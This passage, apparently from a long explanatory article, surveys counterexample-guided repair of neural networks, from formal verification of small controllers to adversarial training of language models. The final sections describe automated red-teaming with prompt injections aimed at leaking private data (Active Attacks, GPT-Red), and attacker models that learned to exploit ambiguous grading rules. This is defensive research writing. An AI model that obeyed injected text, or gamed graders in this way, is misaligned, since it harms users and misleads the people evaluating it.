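These networks are tiny by modern standards, with at most a few hundred neurons. Boetius and colleagues also say that a guarantee for 25 images is too small to be useful in practice, and that they chose that number so they could run many experiments. The results show that the loop tends to end when a verifier can handle the network, but they can't show how it would behave on a large language model, because nobody has a verifier that can handle one.

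### False alarms

So far, every counterexample has been an input on which the network actually fails. Many verifiers save time by checking an approximation of the network, which can fail on inputs where the network itself does not.

A common method is to calculate a range that is sure to contain each neuron's output for a whole region of inputs, and to pass these ranges from layer to layer. If the lowest value in the final score's range is acceptable, the network is safe throughout the region. If it isn't, the network may be unsafe somewhere in the region, or the ranges may be too wide.

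For example, suppose a toy network has one input *x* between 0 and 1 and two neurons that both output *x*. Its final score is 0.3 plus the first neuron's output minus the second's. The two outputs cancel, so the score is always 0.3 and the network is safe. But a verifier that keeps only ranges records that each output lies between 0 and 1, not that the two are equal. Its bounds therefore include the case where the first is 0 and the second is 1, which would give a score of −0.7.

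The developer can test an alarm by running the real network on the suspicious input. If the output is acceptable, that input needs no repair. Training on it anyway would waste time and might change the network for no reason. The alarm could also return in every round, so the loop might never end even if the network was already safe.

The verifier can fix this by refining its approximation. If it splits the region of the toy network in half, the two outputs can differ by at most 0.5 within each half, and the lower bound on the score rises to −0.2. With four pieces, they can differ by at most 0.25, so the score cannot fall below 0.05, which completes the proof. Model checking, a method for verifying hardware and software, has a similar loop that uses each false alarm to find where the approximation needs more detail.

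The verifier needs much finer pieces when a network only just meets its specification. If the toy network's score were 0.003 instead of 0.3, the verifier would need 334 pieces, and if the score were exactly zero, no number of pieces would be enough. Repairing with a margin can therefore make the final proof easier and help the loop end.

Splitting also becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Halving the range of each input produces 32 pieces for an aircraft network with five inputs, but 2^784 for a digit image of 784 pixels. The verifier that Boetius and colleagues used therefore split the inputs only for the aircraft networks. For the others, it combined approximate ranges with an exact method that works out which neurons can be active. Exact methods do not raise false alarms, but they can take so long that the developer may not get an answer.

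### What the final proof settles

For requirements that a verifier can check, overfitting to counterexamples is no longer a risk once the loop ends. If an aircraft network has memorised the right advisory at each counterexample and changed nothing else, nearby inputs will still fail, the verifier will find one of them, and the loop will continue. It can stop only when no failures remain in the region, so the final network meets the requirement there regardless of how it learned to.

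The developer can therefore use every counterexample for repair, and need not hold any back as tests of this specification.

However, a proof covers only the inputs in the specification. Solar-Lezama and colleagues used their loop to complete a fast method for multiplying large numbers, and the verifier proved it correct for 12-bit numbers. The program works for numbers of any size, but the programmer has to establish that separately. There is much less reason to expect a neural network to behave well outside the region that the verifier checked.

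The proof also does not cover anything else the model is supposed to do. The robot network whose error more than doubled had a valid proof that it obeyed its rule. The developer still needs an ordinary test set to check the rest of the model's behaviour.

If the specification is wrong, the loop will produce a model that meets the wrong requirement. This may have happened when Boetius and colleagues repaired the 34 aircraft networks to satisfy property 2. The researchers who first found violations of that property had judged the networks' behaviour acceptable, so the repairs may not have made any aircraft safer. They also changed little, with the median repaired network giving the same advice as the original in more than 99 per cent of the situations tested.

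The household robot raises a similar doubt. Its training data came from people who rated how suitable each task was, and about 1.5 per cent of their examples broke the rule about mopping near children. The repaired network follows the rule even where the raters disagreed with it. The raters may have been careless, or the rule may be too strict for a child who is asleep on the sofa. The verifier can't help decide this because it only checks whether the network follows the rule.

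Known failures can still be useful for testing the specification. Before starting the loop, the developer can collect cases that experts or users have independently judged to be bad and check whether the specification forbids them. If it allows one, the specification is incomplete, and a model could pass the final proof and still fail in that way.

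## Changing the model: retraining, constraints and local patches

After a search finds a counterexample, the developer can retrain the network, look for new weights that satisfy explicit constraints, or leave the network unchanged and add a patch that acts only where it fails. Any of these can remove the failure, but they differ in how many similar failures they also remove and in how much they change the model's behaviour beyond what the repair requires.

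### Adding failures to the training data

The simplest repair is to retrain with the counterexamples included. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) did this with a network that finds cars in pictures of roads. A program made the pictures by pasting one to three cars onto a background and varying settings such as their positions and the brightness. Because the program placed the cars, the correct answer for every picture was known, and nobody had to label the counterexamples by hand.

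On ordinary test pictures, the network trained on 1,500 of these pictures had precision (the share of reported cars that were real) and recall (the share of real cars that it reported) of 98 per cent. On a mixed set of held-out counterexamples, precision was 64 per cent and recall 76 per cent. Retraining with cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the old pictures raised these figures to 70 and 81 per cent. Retraining with 750 counterexamples from a random search raised them to 77 and 88 per cent.

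Training on the random search's failures also improved the network's performance on failures found by an adaptive search. Precision on the adaptive search's counterexamples rose from 37 to 59 per cent, nearly as high as the 61 per cent reached by training on that search's own failures. So the gains were not limited to failures found by one search method, although the same program generated every picture.

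Dreossi and colleagues also looked for patterns among the failures. They recorded each one in an error table, with columns for details such as the car model, background and brightness. In one set of 500 failures, a white car seen from behind on a forest road, with the other cars facing the camera, appeared 13 times. They concluded that the network did not detect white cars driving away on forest roads. The table can't establish this alone, because it does not record how often the network handled similar pictures correctly. Still, a search guided by such patterns found 329 failures in 10,000 attempts, compared with 103 for a random search, and training on 250 of the resulting pictures helped about as much as training on 750 random failures. *VERIFAI* (2019), which describes a toolkit that includes this method, lists three ways to obtain the extra pictures: choosing them at random from the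 table, choosing them by similarity to one another, or generating new ones from the main directions in which the failures vary.

Retraining can undo earlier repairs. Dreossi and colleagues repeated the process, training four second-round networks with different numbers of new counterexamples. Three of the four did worse on held-out failures from the first round than the best first-round network, even though the first-round examples were still in the training set. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at about 99 per cent throughout, so testing only on those would not have revealed the decline.

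Each round of searching also took longer. The first three took about 6, 14 and 26 hours, and they stopped the fourth after more than 50. They treat the longer search times as informal evidence that the network was improving. It probably was, but the search was only a falsifier, and the remaining failures may have been of a kind it was bad at finding.

### Training under constraints

Ordinary retraining treats a counterexample as one more example, so the retrained model may still get it wrong if fixing it would make the results on many other examples slightly worse. The developer can prevent this by adding a penalty that grows until the failure disappears.

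Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, use the score *f* introduced earlier, which is negative when the output breaks the requirement. They train the network to minimise

ordinary training error + Σᵢ μᵢ × max(0, −*f*(net_θ(*x*ᵢ))),

where *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the counterexamples. A counterexample that the network now handles correctly adds nothing to the sum. Each penalty weight μᵢ starts at 1 and doubles whenever training ends with that counterexample still failing. A fast falsifier supplies the counterexamples, and a verifier makes the final check.

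They tested this on 36 repair problems from the aircraft networks and compared it with other methods. SpecRepair produced a network that passed the verifier in 28 cases, and the median repaired network gave the same advice as the original in 99.5 per cent of randomly sampled situations. A rival method, nRepair, succeeded in slightly more cases, 29, and was much faster, with a median time of 10 seconds against almost 10 minutes. But its networks agreed with the original only 87.6 per cent of the time.

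All of these successes were on property 2, whose violations may have been harmless. No method repaired the network that violated property 8, the one that violated property 7, or a network that had to meet five properties at once.

Repairing more failures at once can also lower accuracy more. When SpecRepair repaired a network that reads handwritten digits so that its answer for one image stayed the same under small changes to the pixels, accuracy fell from 97.8 to a median of 96.0 per cent. Repairing ten images at once lowered it to 93.1 per cent.

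### The smallest change of weights

Developers often have no access to the original training data, and retraining can change a network in unpredictable ways. In *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020) therefore avoid retraining and look for the smallest change to the weights that corrects the network's outputs on the counterexamples.

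They illustrate the problem with a toy network that has two inputs, two neurons and two possible labels. The neurons are ReLUs, a common type that outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. For the input (3, 4), the neurons compute

- neuron A: 1 × 3 − 2 × 4 = −5, so it outputs 0;
- neuron B: 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2, so it outputs 2.

The score for label 1 is A minus B and the score for label 2 is B minus A, so the network chooses label 2. Suppose label 1 is correct and the developer may change each of the four weights above by at most δ. Goldberger and colleagues require label 1 to score at least as high as label 2. The smallest δ that achieves this is 2/7. B's weights change from 2 and −1 to 12/7 and −9/7, which reduces B's output to zero.

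Both labels now score zero, so this repair has only produced a tie. For label 1 to win outright, neuron A has to switch on, which needs a δ of more than 5/7. The smallest change only just meets the requirement, which is another reason to require a margin. The repair also produced a tie for (2, 3), where the network used to choose label 2. Keeping the weight changes small makes such side effects less likely, but it does not measure them.

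Goldberger and colleagues fix the failing input and use a verifier to search for changes to the weights of one layer, whereas a verifier is normally used to search for a failing input with the weights fixed. They find the smallest change by trying different limits on its size. This search replaces retraining in the repair loop.

The search needs a separate copy of the network for every counterexample, and it can become exponentially harder as the total size grows. When Bauer-Marquart and colleagues tried the method on the aircraft networks, it reached their three-hour limit every time.

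### From a failing point to a failing region

The search is hard because each weight in a ReLU network affects both how large a neuron's output is and whether the neuron is on at all. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) separate these effects by keeping two copies of the network. The first copy stays fixed and determines which neurons are on, while the repair changes only the weights of the second, which calculates the output.

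With the on-off pattern fixed, the output changes in a straight line as the weights of any one layer change. In their example, a network with one input outputs −0.5 when the input is 0.5 and −1 when it is 1.5. The developer wants an output between −1 and −0.8 at the first input, and between −0.2 and 0 at the second. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the changes to three weights, the new outputs are

−0.5 − 0.5*a* and −1 − 1.5*a* + 1.5*b* + *c*.

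The smallest total change is *a* = 0.6, *b* ≈ 1.13 and *c* = 0. Finding it is a linear programming problem, which standard software can solve quickly even with many weights and counterexamples.

The same idea can repair infinitely many inputs at once. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe a digit-reading network that is right 96.5 per cent of the time on clear images but only 20 per cent on foggy ones. Blending a clear image into its foggy version gives a line of images with every amount of fog in between. The network divides this line into a finite number of segments, each with its own on-off pattern, and within a segment the output changes at a constant rate. If the network is right at both ends of a segment, it is therefore right everywhere between them, so the developer only has to repair the ends. The segments do not move during the repair because the copy that sets the on-off pattern does not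 change. The proof covers every amount of fog on that one image. Other foggy digits may improve too, but the developer has to test for that.

A linear region, a set of inputs that share an on-off pattern, is a natural unit for widening a counterexample. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) describes REASSURE, a method that patches the linear region around a failure. It adds one small network that corrects the output in the region and another that quickly reduces the correction to zero outside it. The output doesn't change in any linear region that does not touch the patched one. It changes slightly in neighbouring regions, but if the correction fades steeply enough, the patch can't make a correct region incorrect. Later patches can't break earlier ones either, so this method avoids the problem that Dreossi and colleagues ran into. However,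 the network grows with every patch.

*REGLO*, by Fu, Wang and colleagues, also widens failures to linear regions, but repairs them by changing the network's last layer. Its requirements concern pairs of inputs, such as two loan applicants who differ only in a protected characteristic like sex and should receive similar scores. Because the last layer affects every input, fixing some regions can create violations in others, so the method has to search for violations again after each repair.

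Widening a counterexample into a region is safe only if the same correction is right throughout that region. A region drawn too widely around a property 8 counterexample could include situations in which the aircraft needs to turn, and a provable repair would then guarantee the wrong advice in those situations. Families of training examples carry the same risk. Adding more and more fog eventually produces images that nobody could read, and training the network to answer them confidently would do more harm than good. Using a linear region does not prevent this mistake, because its edges depend on the network and not on what the right answer is.

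### Tracing a collision back to the action that caused it

The methods so far assume that a repair should change the output at the failing input. In a system that acts over time, the mistake may have come much earlier. If a car is half a metre from the vehicle in front and still closing fast, no output can prevent a crash.

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, address this with a method called ReachECO. It works on controllers that divide all possible situations into a grid of cells and take the same action throughout each cell. Training works as usual but produces a logic circuit that an engineer can patch one cell at a time.

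One test is a cruise-control problem in which a car approaches a vehicle moving at constant speed. The controller chooses an action every 0.1 seconds, and the car's speed relative to the vehicle can change by at most 100 metres per second every second, about ten times what real brakes achieve. If the car is closing at *v* metres per second, then even with maximum braking it can avoid a collision only if the gap is more than *v*²/200 metres.

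Suppose the gap is 20 metres and the car is closing at 60 metres per second. It needs 18 metres to stop, so it is still safe. But the controller coasts for one step before braking as hard as it can.

| Time | Gap | Closing speed | Is there still a safe action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 20 m | 60 m/s | Yes, full braking |
| 0.1 s | 14 m | 60 m/s | No |
| 0.2 s | 8.5 m | 50 m/s | No |
| 0.3 s | 4 m | 40 m/s | No |
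| 0.4 s | 0.5 m | 30 m/s | No, it crashes during the next step |

ReachECO would trace this crash back as follows.

1. A verifier works forward from the starting situations, calculating everything the car could do, and finds a possible collision just after 0.4 seconds.
2. ReachECO looks for another action at 0.4 seconds that would avoid the collision. There isn't one.
3. It moves back one step and looks for an action at 0.3 seconds that would keep the car safe for two steps. Each further move back adds another step that the car has to survive.
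4. At 0.0 seconds it finds that full braking keeps the car safe for all five steps. It records this as a constraint on the controller.
5. A solver looks for one action per cell that satisfies all the constraints found so far, staying close to the original controller. If two constraints conflict, ReachECO goes back further to find another way to satisfy them.
6. The verifier then checks again from the earliest point that the change could affect.

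ReachECO works with boxes of situations instead of single situations like those in the table. It can also record which boxes are bound to fail, so that it doesn't have to analyze them again. The finished patch adds a stored correction to the output when the situation falls in a repaired cell and leaves the output unchanged everywhere else.

Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends, because there are finitely many cells and actions, and that any controller it returns as safe is safe in the modelled system. The procedure may also end without an answer, because no safe controller exists, the verifier's approximations are too coarse, or the search did not consider the right actions.

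### How much the cruise-control repairs changed

Before repair, the five trained controllers had collision rates of 12 to 33 per cent in simulated runs. ReachECO repaired all five. Kresse and colleagues compared it with fine-tuning and REASSURE on both grid controllers and ordinary ReLU networks.

| Repair | Controller | Given the doomed states? | Situations with a changed output | Average change in output | Time | Proved safe? |
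|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Grid | Yes | 8.2% | 0.036 | 2 s | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on counterexamples | Grid | Yes | 96.9% | 0.324 | 25 s | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on counterexamples | ReLU | Yes | 47.8% | 0.036 | 29 min | Yes |
| REASSURE | ReLU | Yes | 1.2% | 0.003 | 88 s | Could not be checked |
| ReachECO | Grid | No | 12.6% | 0.057 | 19 s | Yes |
| Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning | ReLU | No | 41.4% | 0.151 | 47 s | No |

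The percentages count the situations in which the controller's output moved by more than a millionth, on a scale from −1 (full acceleration) to 1 (full braking), so a change too small for a passenger to feel counts as much as an emergency stop. The average change over all situations takes size into account. For grid controllers, ReachECO caused far less change than fine-tuning on both measures. But the fine-tuned ReLU network had the same average change as ReachECO's controllers, 0.036. Fine-tuning that network made small changes in almost half of all situations, whereas ReachECO made larger ones in a twelfth of them. A developer who wants to review every change would prefer the patch, but the figures don't show that it disturbed the controller less overall.

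Both fine-tuning methods that used counterexamples trained on the corrected actions and, to help preserve the old behaviour, on 100,000 of the original controller's safe actions, but the grid controller still changed almost everywhere.

REASSURE changed the least, partly because the ReLU network it repaired was already safer than most of the grid controllers. But the verifier for that network could not handle the patched version, so nobody knows whether the repair was complete. A developer who wants proof that a repair is complete needs a verifier that can handle the repaired model.

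Fine-tuning never produced a safe controller when the repair method had no information about which situations were doomed. Kresse and colleagues trained five networks with a reward for keeping their distance and tested each at ten points during training. Every version still crashed in some simulated runs that started close to the limit, so they did not attempt a proof. ReachECO succeeded without that information, but it was helped by having only one alternative action to try, full braking. With a choice of 11 actions, the search was too slow for the full problem. On a smaller version with gaps of up to 30 metres, the 11-action search took an average of 163 seconds if ReachECO stored no doomed states, 29 seconds if it stored them as it found them, and 3 seconds if it had them all from the start.

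The repairs also raised the controllers' average reward in simulation from 2,434 to 3,861. Most of this gain probably came from avoiding crashes, since each collision carried a large penalty.

### Failures that simulation misses

In another test, Car2D, a simulated car had to steer between obstacles to reach a goal. It did so safely in all 1,000 simulated runs, enough for 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of such runs would fail. But the verifier found a possible violation after three steps and could not certify the controller.

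ReachECO took 42 seconds to produce a controller that passed verification, and changed 39 of 40,000 cells, or about 0.1 per cent. The simulated runs had almost never entered several of the repaired areas. These areas may contain rare failures that the simulations missed, or the verifier's approximation may have raised false alarms. Kresse and colleagues can't tell which. If the alarms were false, these small changes were unnecessary for safety but still made a proof possible.

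The analysis of future steps can make a patch much smaller, as in a test where a spacecraft must slow down as it approaches a dock. Without that analysis, a developer could patch every cell from which the controller might break the speed limit on the next step, whether or not the spacecraft could ever reach that cell. For one of the three controllers, Kresse and colleagues estimate that this would add at least 120,000 basic circuit elements, compared with about 6,400 for ReachECO's patch. It would add at least 87,000 to another controller, even though the verifier could prove that controller safe from the required starting area without any repair.

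### Repairing a proof when a new obstacle appears

A controller can also become unsafe because its environment has changed. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a controller that was proved safe but later meets an obstacle the proof did not cover.

The proof takes the form of a barrier certificate, a function *B* that gives every state of the system a number. It is zero or less wherever the system can start and positive wherever the system is unsafe. From any safe state, it also satisfies

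*B*(next state) ≤ λ × *B*(current state), where λ is between 0 and 1.

If *B* is zero or less now, it will be zero or less after the next step, so the system can never reach an unsafe state. A new obstacle breaks the proof because *B* may be negative in places that are now dangerous.

Lv and colleagues draw a box around the obstacle and keep the old controller and certificate outside it. Inside, they first keep the controller and adjust only the last layer of the network that computes the certificate, which is a linear programming problem. If that fails, they adjust the controller as well. If that also fails, they retrain both within the box. Finally, they check that the system can't go from safe to unsafe as it crosses the edge of the box.

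They introduced five obstacles, one after another, in each of four simulated control problems. Local repair restored the proof every time. Retraining the whole controller and certificate succeeded within the two-hour limit only for the first obstacle in three of the problems. In those three cases, local repair was about 22, 26 and 3.5 times as fast as retraining, an average of 17.3.

After five obstacles were added, the repaired controllers earned on average 16.2 per cent less reward than the originals had before. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, because a safe route around an obstacle can be longer.

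The size of the box strongly affected repair. Lv and colleagues varied it for the third obstacle on two of the problems. At 60 per cent of the standard size, repair failed, perhaps because the system had too little room to steer away. At 80 and 100 per cent, adjusting the certificate's last layer was enough and took 8 to 15 seconds. At 120 per cent, the controller had to change too. At 140 per cent, only retraining within the box worked, and it took about 7 minutes on one problem and 14 on the other. Lv and colleagues suggest starting with a box twice the size of the obstacle.

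Lv and colleagues assume that the system's sensors have already located the obstacle correctly, and the new proof may not hold if the location is wrong. Changing only the last layer may also be too restrictive for more complicated problems, and they plan to extend the method to other layers.

### The limit of scale

Researchers have obtained these proofs only for small systems, or for small parts of the input space of larger ones. The cruise-control problem has two inputs, the steering and docking problems have four, and the aircraft networks have five. Digit images have 784, but the proofs about them cover tiny changes to chosen images or a single line between two images. Sotoudeh and Thakur can quickly find the necessary segments for a line through a large network or a flat surface through a medium-sized one, but not for a region with many dimensions. Kresse and colleagues call scaling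 to more dimensions the most important remaining challenge.

Repair methods that don't provide a proof can handle larger networks. In *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimate which neurons contribute most to a failure, then search for better weights for those neurons alone. Their repairs usually reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs by less than two percentage points, but failures that the tests missed may remain.

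Of the methods described here, adding failures and similar cases to the training data is the easiest for developers to apply to a chatbot, because it doesn't require a verifier or a precisely defined region of inputs.

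## Training on failures found by red teams

Nobody can check every input to a chatbot, so a red team replaces the verifier in the repair loop, and the developer trains the model on the failures the team finds. This process never proves that the model has no failures left. It is a form of adversarial training, which researchers first developed for image classifiers and now use on language models.

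### The worst input the search can find

For an image classifier, the failures are usually pictures with tiny changes that make the network give the wrong answer. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, write the aim of adversarial training as

min_θ Σᵢ max_δ∈Δ ℓ(net_θ(*x*ᵢ + δ), *y*ᵢ).

Here *x*ᵢ is a training picture, *y*ᵢ is its correct label, δ is a change to the picture, Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make, and ℓ measures how wrong the network's answer is. The inner part finds the most harmful change to each picture. The outer part searches for the weights θ that minimize the total error on these changed pictures.

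Developers can only approximate the inner part for a large network. The usual method is projected gradient descent.

1. Start with a small random change to the picture.
2. For each pixel value, work out whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, and move it a small step in that direction.
3. If a value has moved further than the limit allows, bring it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, then train the network on the altered picture.

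For a browser agent, *x*ᵢ would be a user's task, δ the text that an outsider can place where the agent will read it, and ℓ a score for obeying that text. Words can't change in small steps as pixels can, so a person or another model usually searches for δ.

The error that the search finds can't be higher than the true worst case, and it may be much lower. Training reduces only the error that the search finds, either by removing the failures or by changing the model so that this particular search no longer reaches them. The search may find nothing in either case, so an empty result doesn't prove that the failures are gone.

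### Why the two sides can go round in circles

In the loop with a verifier, every new candidate has to handle all the earlier counterexamples. In adversarial training, attacks are often found by searching against the current model, and nothing guarantees that the model will still resist earlier attacks. The attacker and the model may then keep adapting to each other without settling.

Suppose a browser agent must guard against injections in both emails and calendar entries, and guarding one more closely means guarding the other less closely. Let *d* measure how much the agent favours guarding emails, and *a* how much the attacker favours attacking through calendar entries, with zero meaning an even balance. The attacker does better when it attacks the less guarded place, so its extra success is *a* × *d*. In each round, the attacker raises *a* by a tenth of *d*, and training lowers *d* by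 a tenth of *a*.

If the agent starts by guarding emails, the attacker moves to the calendar. Training then moves the guard to the calendar, the attacker goes back to emails, and so on. There is a balance point at *a* = *d* = 0, where neither side can gain by moving, but the two sides never reach it. The squares of the new values add up to

(*a* + 0.1*d*)² + (*d* − 0.1*a*)² = 1.01 × (*a*² + *d*²),

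so each round takes them slightly further away, and their distance from the balance point doubles about every 140 rounds. A developer who tested only on the latest attacks would see one successful repair after another.

Keeping the old attacks in the training set helps because the agent then has to handle old and new attacks at once. Training against several different opponents can help for a similar reason. It would be better still if the agent learned something that works against both old and new attacks, such as whose instructions to follow, because it would not have to get worse at handling one to get better at handling the other.

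### Robust overfitting in image classifiers

Even when the search works well, training for too long can make a model less robust. Rice and colleagues measured robust error, the share of test images that a network misclassifies under a projected gradient descent attack. On CIFAR-10, robust error fell to 43.2 per cent partway through training and then rose to 51.4 per cent by the end, although the network kept improving on attacked versions of its training images. They call this robust overfitting and found it on all four image datasets they tried.

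| Pictures | Lowest robust error during training | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet, with changes half as large | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The results in the middle column look slightly better than they should, because Rice and colleagues used the test images to choose the best checkpoint. But CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so luck could explain only about one point of the eight-point gap.

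The network probably overfits because all the altered pictures come from the same originals. It is not memorising a fixed list of counterexamples, since the search produces new altered pictures on every pass through the training set. A developer who generates thousands of versions of the resignation email could see the same overfitting.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, or ending training when robust error on a validation set stops falling. Rice and colleagues found that an older training method, stopped early, matched nearly all the gains reported for newer methods. TRADES, a well-known newer method, had a published robust error of 43.4 per cent, which the older method matched. When they ran TRADES to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6 per cent. Much of the apparent progress in repair methods therefore came from when developers stopped training.

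None of the other standard remedies for overfitting beat early stopping alone. Adding unlabelled pictures sometimes did, although the results fluctuated widely during training. That would fit the explanation that the network needs more original pictures rather than more altered copies.

### Questions written to fool a model

Language researchers first paid people to search for failures. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), writers tried to fool a model at natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models became more robust over three rounds, and training on the new examples gave the best results at the time on existing benchmarks. However, the researchers noted that trying to fool a model gave writers a better incentive to do good work. The improvement might therefore have come from more careful writing rather than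 from the failures themselves.

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested this by having 741 people write questions about the opening 100 words of Wikipedia articles. They randomly assigned each writer to fool the language model BERT, to fool another model called ELECTRA, or to write ordinary questions with no model involved. Everyone received the same basic pay, and writers in the first two groups could double theirs if the model got all their questions wrong.

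Kaushik and colleagues then built three training sets of equal size from the same passages. The first contained only questions that had fooled the model. The second was a random sample of all the questions the same group had written, including those the model had answered correctly. The last contained ordinary questions. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers RoBERTa gave after training on each of the sets built around BERT. RoBERTa was a third model, which none of these writers had tried to fool.

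| Test questions | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on a random draw from the same writers | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| DROP, also written to fool models | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| SQuAD | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| NewsQA | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| TriviaQA | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |

Training on adversarial questions improved results on other adversarial questions but worsened them on most other questions. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT itself, training on ordinary questions gave significantly better results than training on adversarial ones on nine of 12 outside datasets, by more than ten points on six of them. Adding BERT's original training data to the adversarial questions reduced the gap on some datasets but did not eliminate it.

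More surprisingly, questions the model had failed were usually worse for training than a random sample from the same writers. One reason may be that the failures were not representative of the task. Of 1,130 questions that BERT got wrong, only 50 began with "when", compared with 148 of 1,130 ordinary ones. BERT was probably good at dates, so writers who wanted the bonus avoided them, leaving few questions about dates in the training set. A developer repairing a chatbot may have the same problem if the training set contains only a red team's successful attacks. Adding ordinary requests and attacks that the model resisted would probably make the set more balanced.

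### Twenty rounds of adversarial data

Kaushik and colleagues collected their questions in a single round, against fixed models. Other studies had run up to three rounds, which fixed some kinds of error but reliably helped only on adversarial tests. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20 rounds of data collection for natural language inference, with writers trying to fool a model that kept improving. They also collected ordinary examples about the same small set of paragraphs.

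On a test set compiled by experts, the model trained on all 20 rounds of adversarial examples made 26 per cent fewer errors than one trained on ordinary examples. It scored 84.4 per cent, which implies about 79 per cent for the other model. People scored 93.2 per cent.

Over the first four rounds, however, the ordinary examples had produced the better model, so stopping after three rounds would have led to the opposite conclusion. Wallace, Williams and colleagues argue that each round exposes only some of what a model gets wrong, so the developer needs many rounds to cover most of the task. They also found that the adversarial examples had more varied vocabulary and sentence structure, and fewer accidental clues to the right answer.

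Wallace, Williams and colleagues found no gain from the adversarial examples on two test sets from outside the study. The repairs extended beyond the specific failures the writers had found, but perhaps not to other kinds of text. The twenty rounds were also a very thorough search of only a few paragraphs, and a chatbot developer has much more to cover.

### Letting a model do the attacking

Finding failures by hand is slow. The single round that Kaushik and colleagues ran took seven months, including pilot studies, and cost about $50,000. A language model can write attacks much faster, but one trained with reinforcement learning tends to keep producing the same kind of attack once it finds one that earns a reward.

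*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) repairs the target model during the search for failures. An attacker model writes prompts meant to draw harmful replies from the target, and a classifier scores the replies. At regular intervals, the researchers fine-tune the target to refuse the prompts that have worked so far. Those prompts then stop earning a reward, so the attacker has to find different ones. The researchers also reset the attacker to its original weights each time, so that it doesn't keep writing the kinds of prompts it learned earlier.

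The final model is trained on the prompts from every round together. This makes the loop more like program synthesis, although fine-tuning can't guarantee that the model will handle every earlier prompt.

They tested the method on four small language models and compared it with the old method, in which the same attacker works against a target that never changes. Models trained on the new method's prompts resisted an average of 99.7 per cent of attacks from a range of methods, compared with 91.0 per cent for models trained on the old method's prompts and 39.6 per cent for models with no extra safety training. When each attacker targeted a model trained on the other's prompts, the new one succeeded 31 per cent of the time and the old one 0.07 per cent. The new method added only about 6 per cent to the training time.

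The same classifier supplied the attacker's reward and labelled replies in the tests as harmful or harmless. If it misses some kinds of harmful reply, the attacker got no reward for eliciting them and the tests would not reveal them.

### How GPT-Red works

OpenAI has used a similar approach on a far larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, then its best model, and used about as much computing power as it spends on reinforcement learning for a production model. Each round of training goes as follows.

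1. The system picks a task, such as searching the web or reading email, and one of several defenders to carry it out.
2. It picks a place where an outsider could have put text, and gives GPT-Red a harmful goal, such as getting the defender to leak private data.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, revises it as often as the limits allow, and submits a final version.
4. Automatic checks reject the attack if it breaks the rules, for instance by being too long. A rejected attack earns nothing.
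5. The defender meets the attack in the middle of its task. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one if it resists the attack and still finishes what the user asked for.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The defender must also finish the task, because otherwise a defender that refused to do anything would look perfectly safe. The checks in step 4 are meant to catch false counterexamples, much as a developer tests a verifier's alarm by running the real network, but they missed some. Some of the attackers learned to exploit ambiguous rules, under which the automatic grader would mark a reasonable reply as a failure. Training on such a case would teach the defender the wrong lesson. OpenAI says in a later addition to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it has since improved the grading in its tests of direct injections, where the attack arrives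 in a chat message rather than in a web page or email.

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on direct injections to test whether the attacker needs to learn. They trained defenders against a fixed language model, a fixed model that could test and revise its attacks, and an attacker that trained alongside the defender. The defenders trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out tests, presumably because training against a fixed attacker helps less as the defender improves.

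The attacker's success rate dropped whenever the defender learned to resist a strategy, and rose again when the attacker found a new one. But both seem to have improved overall rather than cycling through the same strategies. Later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones against every saved version of the defender, and the defender's robustness on held-out tests rose fairly steadily. If the defender had kept losing its old repairs, its robustness would probably have fallen from time to time.

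In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training it against many defenders, each robust to different attacks, forced it to look for each one's particular weakness. To check this, the researchers took the attacks that had worked on one of nine fixed defenders and replayed them against the other eight. The attacks did not always carry over, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each defender and gives some evidence that using many defenders makes the attacks more varied. The researchers give no figure for how much more robust a model becomes when it trains on these attacks.

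GPT-Red is much better than human red-teamers at finding failures on at least some tasks. OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a test based on scenarios from a public red-teaming competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for the human competitors. Some of its advantage came from being able to test drafts of its attacks. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans with a single attempt and much better when it could test and revise. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues caution that people may still think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

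### How OpenAI tested the repair

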